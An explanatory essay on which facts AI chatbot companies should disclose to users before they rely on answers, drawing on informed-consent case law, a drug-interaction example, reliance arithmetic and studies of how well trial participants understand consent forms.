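# What users must be told about an AI system before they rely on it

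## The question, and the terms needed to discuss it

Disclosure about an AI system is whatever the company tells users about it, such as that a program is answering, what information the program can access, whose instructions it follows, and how often it is wrong. The question is which of these facts people need before they rely on an answer, and how a company should present them so that non-experts understand. People in medicine have debated the same question for decades under the name of informed consent, but it is fairly new for AI.

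Suppose a man takes verapamil for his blood pressure and has just brought home Paxlovid, an antiviral pill for Covid-19. He asks a chatbot whether he can take the two together. Then he asks whether it can see his prescriptions, and how sure it is of its answer.

The pair is a real one. MedCity News (2023) reported a study in which researchers put that question, among others, to the ChatGPT of the time, which replied that the drugs do not interact. They do, and together they can lower blood pressure dangerously. Only a quarter of ChatGPT's answers in the study were satisfactory, and every reference it offered in support was made up. That was three years ago, and a current model would probably get this pair right. But the man can't tell from the reply in front of him whether he has got the good answer or the bad one. Before he swallows anything, he would want to know:

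- whether a person or a program is answering, and if a program, which one
- whether it looked the pair up somewhere current or composed the answer from what it picked up in training
- whether it knows about his other medicines and his medical history, or only the two names he typed
- how often answers of this kind are wrong, and whether they tend to miss dangers or to invent them
- whether "I'm fairly confident" in a reply tracks anything
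- whether anyone has instructed it to steer him, towards a particular pharmacy, say
- who else can read what he typed

For a ChatGPT user, the answer to his question about the prescriptions depends on where he lives, what he has connected and how he has set his permissions. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (23 July 2026) announced that users in the United States could connect their medical records. Someone in France cannot. If an American user has connected nothing, ChatGPT has only the two drug names and whatever he has told it before. If he has connected his records, OpenAI warns that the medication list may still include drugs he has stopped taking. The announcement also promised that ChatGPT would, by default, ask before using the records. According to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*, connections made since September instead follow the user's general setting for plugins,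 which is "Allow low-risk actions" unless he has changed it. Someone who read the July announcement carefully and connected his records in October would therefore misunderstand his own permissions.

Access to records can matter a good deal. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) covered the press preview for an earlier version of the product, where the OpenAI executive Fidji Simo described being in hospital with an infection. A junior doctor had prescribed a standard antibiotic. ChatGPT, which had Simo's medical history, flagged that the drug could reactivate a dangerous infection from years before. This is a company's account of its own product, but a system that had only the name of the antibiotic could not have given that warning.

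Research gives no single number for how sure the system is. In *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave three models lists of four to six drugs, each containing one interacting pair. The models found the pair between 69% and 80% of the time, and their answers often changed when the researchers repeated a question. These models were small or ageing and worked from memory. A newer model erred by reporting too many interactions. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients and asked it to report only major or forbidden combinations. It raised 726 alerts, and for 349 of them, nearly half, the standard checking software listed no interaction at all. The software can also be wrong,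 and neither study tested the case discussed here, a current chatbot with web search checking two common medicines.

### What produces the reply

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text, and then on feedback, that produces its answers piece by piece. OpenAI (2023) explains that it first shows the model trillions of words and has it repeatedly predict the next word. After months of this, the model can continue almost any text but is awkward to talk to. If a user asks for a story about a princess, it may just continue the user's sentence by adding that the princess loves horses. In the second stage, people write sample answers and rate the model's own, and further training pushes it towards the answers they preferred. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the text comes from the public internet, from other organisations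 under agreements, and from users, trainers and researchers.

An LLM answers the man's question by computing a likely next fragment of text (a word or part of one), adding it to the text so far, and repeating the process. On its own, it has no table of interactions to look up, and OpenAI's *Approach to data and AI* describes the models as "learning machines, not databases". A pharmacist's interaction checker does look the pair up in a database, and Blotske and colleagues note that it makes no mistakes about the interactions its database holds.

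A chatbot is a product that lets people converse with an LLM, and it usually adds things the bare model lacks, such as web search, file access or connected records. It also comes with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions from the company running it. The model receives these instructions along with the user's question, and the user usually doesn't see them. These additions can change an answer completely. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the published system prompt for one of its models, has a passage on over-the-counter medicines for children. The model must ask for the child's age and weight if it has neither, and search the web for the product's label. If search is off, or the label doesn't turn up, it must not give a dose from memory. A parent who asks the same model the same question can therefore get a dose or a referral to the pharmacist, depending on whether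 web search is turned on in the settings. The passage doesn't cover two adult prescriptions, so it doesn't help the man with the verapamil.

### Provider and deployer

More than one company may be involved in producing an AI system's reply. The European Union's AI Act separates two roles, and most people now use the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses a system in a personal, non-professional activity, so these people are only users.

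OpenAI fills both roles with ChatGPT, but it also sells access to its models to other businesses. In 2023 it counted thousands of organisations building on them, including Duolingo, Spotify and Morgan Stanley. If a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website that runs on an OpenAI model, the chain is the deployer. It writes the system prompt, decides whether the chatbot can search or see customers' prescriptions, and may have paid for extra training to suit its brand. If it had the system built and offers it under its own name, it may count as a provider too. Neither company can answer all of the man's questions alone, because OpenAI knows how the underlying model did in testing and the pharmacy knows what it told the chatbot to do.

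### Three channels of self-description

An AI product can describe itself to users in notices on the screen, in documents, and in the model's own words.

Notices are the shortest disclosures and reach the most people. Whoever builds the interface controls them, so the provider controls the notices in its own app and the deployer controls those on its own website. The law dictates some of the content. In the EU, the transparency duties covered by the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) have applied since 2 August 2026.

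Documents such as terms of service, help pages and system cards can hold as much detail as a provider wants to include, but few users open them. System cards are reports that providers publish on how a new model did in testing. They describe the model as the provider tested and ran it, which may differ from the product in front of the user. Anthropic's system card for its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models reports that they did worse than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the system prompt of Anthropic's own app largely fixed the problem. A deployer who builds on the same model writes a different system prompt, so its users can't assume that they have the fix.

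A model generates its own words, but the provider shapes them through training, and whoever writes the system prompt shapes them further. Much of what a chatbot "knows" about itself is text in that prompt. In its prompt, Anthropic tells the model its name, lists sister products, adds that the model's "product knowledge ends here", and directs questions about prices and message limits to a support page. Anthropic also explains there that someone who picked its more powerful Fable model may be getting an answer from Opus 5, because a safety mechanism redirects some queries. Without that paragraph, the model would have no good way to explain the switch to a puzzled user. Anthropic is unusually open about its prompts, but Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, notes that it publishes them for its consumer apps and not for Claude Code or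 Claude Cowork, its tools for programming and office work.

### Disclosed, accurate, understood, acted on

Saying that a company "told" its users something can mean up to four things: the company disclosed it where users could find it, the statement was accurate, users understood it, and it changed what they did. Any of the four can be false while the others are true. Comprehension here means that a user understands the statement well enough to repeat it correctly or apply it to their own case.

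OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT?*, a help page for beginners, contains inaccurate disclosures. In August 2026 it still described ChatGPT as built on GPT-3.5, "not connected to the internet" and limited in its knowledge of events after 2021. By then ChatGPT had been searching the web for years, and a month earlier OpenAI had named GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as the models behind its health answers. On the page, OpenAI also asks people not to share sensitive information in their conversations, but it invites users of its health product to connect their medical records.

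An accurate statement can still mislead. Ceylan and colleagues report an "overall accuracy" of 65.5% for GPT-5. This is how often GPT-5 and the checking software gave the same severity grade, major or forbidden, among the 84 patients for whom the software had found a serious interaction. A notice that repeated the figure would quote the paper correctly, but most readers would take it as the chance that an answer about their medicines is right.

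OpenAI's warning about stale medication lists is better because it is accurate and anyone can understand it. But no wording can ensure that the man then opens the list and deletes the drug he stopped taking in March. A warning can also change people's behaviour without their understanding it, as when a vague warning scares someone away from a system that would have helped.

The aim is appropriate reliance, which means acting on a system's answers when they are good enough for the purpose, and checking or not using them when they aren't. How good is good enough depends on how much harm a mistake could do. If the chatbot wrongly tells the man that his two drugs are safe together, he may collapse. If it wrongly tells him they clash, he loses ten minutes calling a pharmacist or, more seriously, stops taking a drug he needs without calling. So he might reasonably act on a warning by calling the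 pharmacist, but still refuse to act on an all-clear.

Understating what a system can do is therefore also inaccurate. Companies may find this mistake safer because they are unlikely to be sued for it, but it harms users. Someone who believes the GPT-3.5 page has no reason to ask about a medicine approved in 2024. He may also assume that the chatbot cannot see his records, which could be false.

### How many people this concerns

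Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 49% use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. Pew changed the question's wording between the surveys, so the size of the rise is approximate. About a quarter (24%) use one daily. The most common purpose is searching for information (42% of all adults), and 38% of employed adults use chatbots for work. One in five adults, or about two in five chatbot users, gets medical advice from them, and one in ten adults turns to them for emotional support. The survey predates the July launch of connected health records. OpenAI has reported that more than 300 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about health every week.

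Most chatbot users are at least somewhat confident in their ability to use one. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *What do Americans think AI is?*, which draws on the same survey, that 18% of adults were extremely or very confident, 22% were somewhat confident, and 8% had little or no confidence. Nearly all the rest were non-users. Among users, more than a third were highly confident and about one in six had little or no confidence. Gottfried and colleagues also found that six in ten people who never use a chatbot gave lack of interest as a major reason, with worries about privacy and accuracy next.

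Someone who can use a chatbot may still be unable to catch its mistakes. Guskin and Schreier (2026), in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, reported for ABC News on a May poll by the health-research organisation KFF. About 29% of adults used AI at least monthly for health information or advice, and 56% of them said they were confident that they could tell what was true from what was false in the answers, though this self-rating doesn't show whether they could.

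## Which facts count as material: the test from informed-consent law

A company could tell the man with the verapamil thousands of true things about its chatbot, but most would be useless to him. Doctors also have to choose which facts to tell a patient before an operation. Since the 1950s, courts in the United States, Australia and Britain have had to decide which facts a doctor must disclose. The standard in the leading cases has shifted from what doctors usually mention to what is material, meaning what a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably find significant for the decision.

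### How the test developed

Martin Salgo had cramps in his legs bad enough to make him limp. In January 1954, doctors at Stanford's hospital in San Francisco injected a liquid that shows up on X-rays into his aorta, the body's main artery, to find out where it was blocked. He woke the next morning with both legs permanently paralysed. The doctors admitted that they had not explained the possible dangers. The California Court of Appeal, in *Salgo v. Leland Stanford etc. Bd. Trustees* (1957), held that a doctor is liable for withholding facts that a patient needs for "an intelligent consent", and may not play down known dangers to get the patient to agree. But the judges also left doctors some discretion, because hearing every remote risk might frighten a patient out of an operation that was nearly safe. (They overturned Salgo's award of more than $200,000, but mainly because the trial judge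 had misdirected the jury on a different point.)

Three years later, the Supreme Court of Kansas explained how far that discretion went in *Natanson v. Kline* (1960). Irma Natanson had cobalt radiation treatment after an operation for breast cancer, and it destroyed skin, cartilage and bone in parts of her chest. Cobalt was new, and a patient could not have known how dangerous it was. Her radiologist testified that he knew he was "taking a chance", but no evidence showed that he had told her. The court ordered a new trial. It wrote that a doctor must explain the treatment and its dangers "in language as simple as necessary", but only has to disclose what a reasonable medical practitioner would disclose in the same circumstances. Saying nothing was therefore hard to defend, but if a doctor had said something, whether it was enough depended largely on the views of other doctors.

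Jerry Canterbury, 19, had severe pain between his shoulder blades, and his surgeon, William Spence, recommended an operation on his spine. When Canterbury's mother telephoned to ask whether it was serious, Spence replied "not anymore than any other operation". The day after surgery Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. Spence testified that paralysis can be expected in about 1% of these operations even without a fall, and that he thought it bad practice to tell patients so because it might put them off surgery they needed. The trial judge ruled for Spence without letting the jury decide. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered a new trial in which a jury would decide whether a 1% risk of paralysis was large enough to require a warning.

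The judges in that case refused to let medical custom set the standard. They doubted that doctors had a real custom about what to tell patients, and suspected that expert witnesses would present their own habits as custom. They also thought a professional standard would give doctors a decision that belonged to the patient. A doctor must therefore tell patients what they need to know to choose, including the dangers of the treatment, the alternatives, and what is likely to happen without treatment. Whether a danger is material depends on how likely and how serious it is, so even a very small chance of death or serious disablement can count. Doctors need not mention dangers that everyone knows about, such as infection after surgery, or those the patient has already discovered.

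Refusing treatment can be more dangerous than accepting it. Rena Truman saw her family doctor, Claude Thomas, often between 1964 and 1969. He testified that he had repeatedly told her to have a pap smear, which detects cervical cancer early, and that she had declined at least twice because of the cost. He never explained what the test was for. She died of cervical cancer at 30, and experts testified that a test at any time in those years would probably have saved her life. In *Truman v. Thomas* (1980), the Supreme Court of California held, four to three, that a doctor whose patient declines a test must explain the material risks of going without it. The dissenting judges predicted that doctors would spend most of their day explaining tests to healthy people. Friedman (1981), in *Informed Dissent*, also thought the majority had stretched the doctrine too far, and proposed a uniform statute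 and "dissent forms" instead. The majority's rule has an obvious counterpart for AI, because a person who ignores a chatbot's correct warning without having been told how reliable such warnings are may come to as much harm as one who trusts a wrong answer.

In *Rogers v. Whitaker* (1992), the High Court of Australia held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that the particular patient would. Maree Whitaker had been almost blind in her right eye since an injury at age nine. In 1984 a surgeon, Christopher Rogers, operated on that eye to remove scar tissue and, he hoped, restore some sight. The operation caused inflammation in her left eye, and she lost the sight in that eye too. This happens in about one in 14,000 such operations, or slightly more often after an earlier injury like hers.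 Rogers said it had not occurred to him to mention the risk. But Whitaker had questioned him "incessantly" about complications, and had even asked whether something could be put over her good eye during surgery to protect it. She never asked whether an operation on one eye could harm the other, and some doctors believed that only this exact question would have required an answer. The court let her award of more than $800,000 stand.

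Britain's highest court adopted the same two-part test in 2015. Nadine Montgomery was diabetic, just over five feet tall, and expecting a large baby. Diabetic mothers have a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders are too wide to follow the head out. Montgomery told her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. McLellan did not mention the risk. She testified that most women who heard of it would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was not in their interests. During the birth the baby's shoulders got stuck, and twelve minutes with little or no oxygen left him with cerebral palsy.

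In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the size of the risk depended on which event the doctor counted. The Scottish courts, which had ruled against Montgomery, looked at the chance of a grave injury to the baby. Even when the baby's shoulders stick during birth, the risk of the kind of oxygen loss that can cause cerebral palsy or death is below 0.1%. The UK Supreme Court looked instead at the roughly one-in-ten chance of the shoulders sticking at all, because this is an emergency in itself, with frightening procedures and serious risks to the mother.

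The judges added that materiality "cannot be reduced to percentages", since it also depends on what the harm would do to the patient's life, how much she wants the benefit, and what else she could choose. The earlier cases support this. The doctor had to disclose the least likely risk in the table, while a claim over a risk about a hundred times more likely never reached a jury.

| Risk the doctor did not mention | How likely | What the court decided |
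|---|---|---|
| Baby's shoulders sticking during birth (UK Supreme Court) | 9–10% | The doctor should have disclosed it |
| Paralysis after spinal surgery (D.C. Circuit) | About 1% | A jury should decide |
| Torn oesophagus during an internal examination (a Washington State case that Friedman describes) | At most 0.75% | The patient's case was too weak for a jury |
| Inflammation that can blind the other, good eye (High Court of Australia) | About 0.007% | The doctor should have disclosed it |

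More disclosure is not always better. The UK Supreme Court warned in the Montgomery case that a doctor does not fulfil the duty to inform by "bombarding the patient with technical information" that she cannot be expected to grasp, or by routinely demanding her signature on a form.

The same court later limited the duty in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). Mr McCulloch had gone into hospital with chest pains. His cardiologist did not suggest an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen, because by then he was not in pain and had no clear diagnosis that called for it. He died of a cardiac arrest the day after he went home, and his family argued that he would have taken the drug and lived if she had mentioned it. The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. If ten treatments are possible but a doctor, supported by a responsible body of medical opinion, considers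 only four reasonable, she must explain the advantages, disadvantages and material risks of those four and need not mention the other six. In Britain, the options a doctor must mention therefore still depend on professional opinion, but what she must say about each one depends on the patient's needs.

### What doctors say, what patients want, what this patient wants

The cases contain three standards for what a doctor must disclose: what doctors customarily say, what a reasonable patient would want to know, and what the particular patient wants to know. Montgomery lost under the first because other obstetricians testified that they would also have kept quiet. She won under the second because most women facing a one-in-ten chance of such an emergency would want to know about it. She also had a good claim under the third because she had told her doctor what she was afraid of.

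The best argument for following custom is that doctors can find out in advance what the law expects of them, by looking it up or asking a colleague. The UK Supreme Court conceded that dropping custom would make lawsuits less predictable. But it pointed out that doctors who disclose different amounts often agree about the medicine and differ only in how much respect they think patients are due. Custom is an even worse guide for chatbots, because companies have had only a few years to form habits and all have the same commercial reason to leave out unflattering facts. If no provider disclosed its error rates, a customary standard would treat the omission as acceptable because every provider did it.

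Telling each patient what that particular patient would want to know would protect people best if doctors could tell what that was. The D.C. Circuit acknowledged this but rejected the standard because doctors would have to guess at each patient's private priorities. A standard that depends on the patient's questions has another problem, which Whitaker's case shows. Asking a precise question about a risk requires already understanding it, so the people who most need the information can only say that they are worried. This is why the British and Australian courts count expressions of concern as well as questions. The man with the verapamil happened to ask whether the chatbot could see his prescriptions, but someone who assumes that it can is in more danger and will never ask.

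The reasonable-patient standard is the workable one for anything a company writes in advance, because the writer will never meet the readers. Its weakness is that reasonable people want different things. Lady Hale observed in the UK Supreme Court that one woman may value a natural birth enough to accept its risks and another may not, and that both are entitled to the facts. So the standard has to cover facts that would matter to many reasonable people, even if others wouldn't care about them.

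### When a doctor may stay silent

Courts recognise three exceptions to the duty to disclose. In an emergency, a doctor may treat an unconscious patient without consent if waiting would do more harm than the treatment could. A patient may also waive disclosure by saying that she would rather not hear about the risks. Finally, under therapeutic privilege, a doctor may withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health.

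Therapeutic privilege is the exception most open to abuse. The D.C. Circuit warned that it could "devour the disclosure rule itself", and held that a doctor may not use it merely because the patient might refuse treatment the doctor thinks she needs. Spence had stayed silent for that reason, and McLellan did the same forty years later. Justice Gaudron, writing separately in the High Court of Australia, would have limited the privilege further, to medical emergencies and patients who cannot take in or weigh the information.

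The exceptions carry over to chatbots fairly well. Someone who asks what to do about a choking child should get the instructions before any remarks about error rates. A user can also decline to read about a system's limits, although clicking past a notice to reach the product is weak evidence that they made that choice. A company that withheld its error rates because users might otherwise leave would be giving the same reason as McLellan, but with less excuse, since she believed her silence was good for her patients.

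### Causation and hindsight

A patient cannot win damages merely because her doctor did not tell her of a risk. She must also show that the risk came about and harmed her, and that she would have chosen differently if she had known. If she already understood the danger, the doctor's silence did not affect her choice. The Supreme Court of Kansas thought a jury might find that this was true of Natanson.

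The last requirement is difficult because the patient says what she would have decided only after the harm has happened. Almost anyone paralysed by an operation will say, and sincerely believe, that a warning would have stopped them from having it. The D.C. Circuit did not want a doctor's liability to depend on a patient's "hindsight and bitterness", so it asked what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided knowing the facts. This rule disadvantages people with unusual preferences. The law lets a patient refuse treatment for any reason, but she gets no compensation for losing the chance to act on a reason that a prudent person would not share. California's Supreme Court went further in Truman's case, holding that the family must show both that a prudent person would have taken the test and that Truman herself would have taken it in time to save her life.

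Montgomery's case avoided the problem of hindsight because the best evidence came from her doctor, McLellan. The trial judge suspected that hindsight had coloured Montgomery's own testimony, but McLellan had said under oath that Montgomery would "no doubt" have requested a caesarean if she had known of the risk, "as would any diabetic today". A doctor who withholds a fact because it would change the patient's mind has more or less admitted that the fact is material.

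Hindsight can affect courts too. In *The Expansion of Liability for Medical Accidents*, Meisel (1977) argued that judges felt it was unfair to leave badly injured patients with nothing when nobody had been careless, and that informed consent had become a way to compensate them. He welcomed the fairer compensation but thought it threatened the doctrine's other functions. That is a reason to decide what people should be told beforehand separately from who should pay afterwards. After a chatbot's mistake has put someone in hospital, any fact missing from its notices will look like the one that would have prevented the harm. It is fairer to ask what the company knew, or should have known, that its users needed to be told when they asked the chatbot.

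### Materiality as arithmetic

For many decisions about AI, a simple calculation shows whether a fact is material. Suppose that acting on a wrong answer is 50 times as bad as the trouble of checking it, say by calling a pharmacist, and that checking always catches the mistake. If the chance of a wrong answer is p, the average harm from relying on answers without checking is 50 × p times the trouble of checking. Relying without checking is better only if 50 × p is less than 1, which means an error rate below 2%.

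Suppose a wrong answer costs a user 50 and checking an answer costs her 1. If she believes the error rate is 1%, she will rely on the answers without checking them, because she expects to lose only 0.5 per question. If the true rate is 5%, she loses an average of 2.5 per question, or 250 over a hundred questions, when checking every answer would have cost 100. The true rate is material because telling her would lead her to check the answers and save 150.

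| User believes | True rate | What the user does | Average cost per question | Cost of the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | Relies | 2.5 | 1 (checking) |
| 5% | 1% | Checks | 1 | 0.5 (relying) |
| 3% | 5% | Checks | 1 | 1 (checking) |

In the second row, the user makes the opposite mistake of overestimating the danger, and loses out by being too careful. In the third row, the user is wrong about the error rate, but her estimate is already on the correct side of the 2% threshold, so correcting it would not change her decision.

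The highest error rate at which it makes sense to rely on an AI system without checking is generally the burden of checking divided by the harm from a mistake. If a mistake is 5 times as bad as having to check, as with a mediocre restaurant recommendation, relying on the system makes sense up to an error rate of 20%. If a mistake is 5,000 times as bad, it makes sense only below 0.02%. The acceptable rate is higher for people who find checking harder, so someone who lives two hours from a pharmacy and has no phone signal could sensibly accept more errors than someone who lives above a pharmacy.

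The number of parameters in a model (the adjustable values set during training) fails this test. Users can't work out how often a model gets drug interactions wrong from the fact that it has a trillion parameters, and if they already know the error rate, they don't need the count. Whether a fact is material depends on the decision, so the same number would be essential to an engineer deciding whether the model will fit on a particular computer.

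The rate also has to describe the event whose consequences the user would bear. The courts in Montgomery's case disagreed about whether to count stuck shoulders or brain damage, and a company can likewise choose whether to report the share of answers with any mistake or only the share with a mistake that could hurt someone. The second share will look better in a notice because it is smaller. To use the 2% line, the man with the verapamil needs to know how often an answer that says "safe" is wrong, because he would act on that answer without checking it.

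The arithmetic is narrower than the legal test, as Whitaker's case shows. On averages alone, a risk of 1 in 14,000 should have stopped her only if losing her good eye was more than 14,000 times as bad as missing the operation's expected benefit, and perhaps it wasn't. The trial judge nevertheless found that she would have refused had she known of the risk. It is hard to call that unreasonable, because people give extra weight to an outcome that would end the life they know, and the law lets them. So a fact that would reverse a sensible person's choice under the arithmetic is certainly material, but people may reasonably care about other facts too.

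### Carrying the doctrine over to AI

The Supreme Court of California gave four grounds for the doctor's duty. Patients know much less than doctors, they have the right to decide what happens to their bodies, their consent is worth something only if it is informed, and they depend on the doctor for the information. An argument for a similar duty towards chatbot users could go like this:

1. People are entitled to decide for themselves whether to act on advice about their own health, money and lives.
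2. To decide sensibly, they need certain facts about the source of the advice, such as how often it is wrong.
3. The company behind a chatbot has these facts or could find them out, and the user cannot get them from the answer.
4. The company invites people to rely on its answers.
5. Anyone who invites others to rely on them, and holds facts that those people need in order to do so safely, should disclose them.
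6. So the company should tell users the facts that a reasonable user would find significant.

Few people would dispute the right to decide, and the arithmetic above shows why people need the facts. The claim about what companies know is only partly true. They can test their models in ways users can't, but a provider may never have measured how its current model handles a particular kind of question, whereas a doctor who quotes a 1% risk bases the number on past operations. Under the D.C. Circuit's test, doctors are responsible for what they should know as well as what they do know. If the same applies to AI companies, a company that invites medical questions has to test its medical answers. A provider that launches a health product and asks users to connect their records plainly invites medical questions, while one whose general-purpose chatbot happens to receive a question about blood pressure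 tablets can make a better case that it doesn't.

The claim that an invitation to rely creates a duty to disclose is the least secure, because it applies a rule for doctors to software companies. A chatbot never touches anyone, but this matters less than it seems, at least for medical answers, where the harm is still bodily. The law on consent grew partly out of battery, the wrong of touching people without permission, but the cases about undisclosed risks mostly rest on negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. The High Court of Australia said that a failure to disclose risks can support only a claim in negligence, and disliked the phrase "informed consent" for suggesting otherwise. In Truman's case, the whole complaint was about a test that the doctor never performed. The lack of physical contact matters more for tax or legal advice. The British judges spoke of risks of injury,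 so their cases give little help to someone who loses money through a bad answer about tax.

A chatbot company's relationship with its users also differs from a doctor's with patients. Both American courts stressed that patients trust their doctors in a way that goes beyond an ordinary commercial deal, which lawyers call a fiduciary relationship. No settled rule makes a chatbot company its customers' fiduciary. This weakens the case for imposing the more demanding parts of a doctor's duty, such as disclosing financial interests or setting out every reasonable alternative. It weakens the case for a duty to warn less, because a company can owe its customers a warning without being their fiduciary. Justice Gaudron saw no basis for treating a doctor's duty to warn as different in nature from any other duty to warn of real and foreseeable risks, and the D.C. Circuit held that doctors' disclosures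 fall under the same principles as those of "others in comparable situations". When the UK Supreme Court considered the complaint that its rule would burden doctors, it remarked that the makers of bottled drinks had no doubt reacted in much the same way to their own duty of care.

The 2023 limit on the duty to disclose doesn't fit AI systems well. It lets British doctors leave out treatment options that a responsible body of medical opinion considers unreasonable. It's hard to say who would make up such a body for chatbots, other than the companies whose disclosures are in question.

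The number of decisions is a more practical difficulty. The doctrine assumes that a patient consents to an operation once, after a conversation. A chatbot user may make twenty small decisions in an afternoon, and would soon stop noticing a warning before each one. Californian courts dealt sensibly with a version of this problem in medicine. As Friedman recounts, an earlier decision, *Cobbs v. Grant*, held that doctors need not give patients a "mini-course in medical science" or go through the minor risks of a common procedure such as a blood test. But small decisions add up, as they did for the user who lost 150 over a hundred questions. Her most important decision is whether to check answers of this kind as a rule, and a company can inform that decision once. It can then interrupt her only for questions where a single mistake could do serious damage.

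The last difference is that the doctor knows why the patient is there. A provider writing a notice does not know whether the reader wants help with a poem or with an insulin dose, and so cannot say which facts are material to that reader's decision. A deployer often knows more. A pharmacy chain can assume that people using the chatbot on its website are asking about medicines, and could give them the error rate for those questions. The conversation itself also provides information. Once the man has typed "verapamil" and "Paxlovid", his purpose is clear, and if he has connected his records, the company holds much of what a doctor would know about him. At that point the second part of the Australian test, about what this particular patient would want to know, starts to apply to the company too.

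When a company doesn't know a user's purpose, the user can do part of the work a doctor would otherwise do. The man knows how badly a mistake could hurt him and how far away the pharmacist is. He doesn't know the error rate and can't work it out himself. If the company tells him the rate for his kind of question, in words he understands, he can weigh the risk without the company having to guess at his circumstances.

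## Being told and understanding: what studies of medical consent found

If a company gives the man with the verapamil an error rate, he still has to understand it. Courts have mostly asked what the doctor disclosed, not whether the patient understood it. In Canterbury v. Spence, the D.C. Circuit held that a doctor who makes a reasonable effort to convey enough information has done his duty even if the patient, through no fault of the doctor's, doesn't fully grasp it.

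In the 1980s the ethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp pointed out that people use "informed consent" in two senses. It can mean permission that satisfies the rules of a hospital or a court, usually a signed form, or it can mean a patient's own decision to authorise a treatment. Patients can't make that decision without substantially understanding the treatment, so a patient can sign the form without having made it. Medical writers now usually want both kinds of consent. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* (Seely, Higgs and Nigh, 2022) lists a check on the patient's comprehension as one of the five parts of the consent process.

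Courts have a good practical reason to ask what the doctor said rather than what the patient understood. A doctor controls what she says but not what the patient takes in, and nobody can establish years later what a patient understood before an operation. If doctors were liable whenever a patient didn't understand, they might avoid the patients who find it hardest. Ethicists ask what the patient understood because a fact can't improve a decision if the person deciding doesn't understand it.

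These positions are easier to reconcile for a chatbot than for a surgeon, who has a new conversation with each patient. The company behind a chatbot writes one notice for millions of people and can test it on a few hundred of them first. Its liability can depend on what it did, but a reasonable effort to inform people should include checking whether they understood.

### How much trial participants understand

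Most of the evidence comes from clinical trials, where researchers already need written consent and can easily add a questionnaire. Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, combined 103 studies published up to October 2013. These covered 135 groups of 8 to 1,789 people, mostly adult patients. In about a quarter of the groups, parents were deciding for their children. Tam and colleagues excluded studies that tried to improve comprehension, so their figures describe ordinary practice.

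| What participants had to know | Share who did | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3% |
| They were taking part in research | 74.7% | 68.8–79.8% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% | 67.9–80.5% |
| Potential benefits | 74.0% | 65.0–81.3% |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1% |
| Risks and side effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4% |
| Confidentiality | 66.2% | 55.3–75.7% |
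| Other treatment was available if they withdrew | 64.1% | 53.7–73.4% |
| The study was comparing treatments | 62.9% | 45.5–77.5% |
| Success was uncertain | 62.4% | 50.1–73.2% |
| At least one risk, by name | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0% |
| What a placebo (dummy treatment) is | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6% |
| Randomisation (chance decides who gets which treatment) | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7% |

Each figure covers only one fact. In a group that matched the averages for purpose, risks and randomisation, at most 52% could have understood all three, and only 24% would have if understanding one had no bearing on understanding the others. People with less schooling understood randomisation, placebo and the right to withdraw less well. Critically ill people, who perhaps had the most at stake, were less likely to be able to name a risk.

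Tam and colleagues also found no improvement in any of these components over 30 years. They suggest that comprehension may already be as high as it can get, that trials have become more complicated, that researchers haven't tried hard enough, or that the data were too limited to show a change. The first explanation is the least likely, because better forms have raised scores in experiments. The forms have certainly become a burden, with those for the large Covid-19 vaccine trials averaging over 8,000 words, according to *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026). Another team published an updated meta-analysis in 2024, but the journal PLoS ONE retracted it (*Retraction*, 2025), so the 2015 figures remain the better guide.

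A later review, *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021), sounds much gloomier. It concluded that only a small minority of patients clearly understood everything they had consented to. It included only the 14 studies that tested people with a published questionnaire, and it reported the range of results without averaging them. Correct answers about randomisation ranged from 10% in one study to 96% in another. In a malaria vaccine trial in Mali, 85% of urban participants but only 21% of rural ones understood that taking part was voluntary.

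The more pessimistic review adds less evidence than it seems to, because 12 of its 14 studies are also among the 103 that Tam and colleagues combined. The other two came out after 2013. The review is more useful for showing how much understanding varied. Understanding of randomisation averaged 52%, but in some places nearly everyone understood it and in others hardly anyone did. This suggests that a good deal depends on who is explaining what to whom.

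### How researchers measure comprehension

Suppose a chatbot company wants to know whether users have understood a notice about drug interactions. It could ask them any of these:

- "True or false: this chatbot sometimes misses dangerous interactions." (recognition)
- "What can go wrong if you rely on this chatbot?" (recall)
- "The chatbot says your two medicines are safe together. What would you do next?" (application)
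- "How well do you understand the chatbot's limits?" (self-rating)

Recognition questions overstate understanding because people can guess. If half the users know the answer to a true-or-false question and the rest guess, 75% will get it right. With four options, a score of 75% means that about 67% knew. Tam and colleagues found lower scores where researchers had used open-ended questions, both for the purpose of the study and for the right to withdraw. Guessing may also partly explain why more people "understood" the risks than could name one, although those two figures come from different studies.

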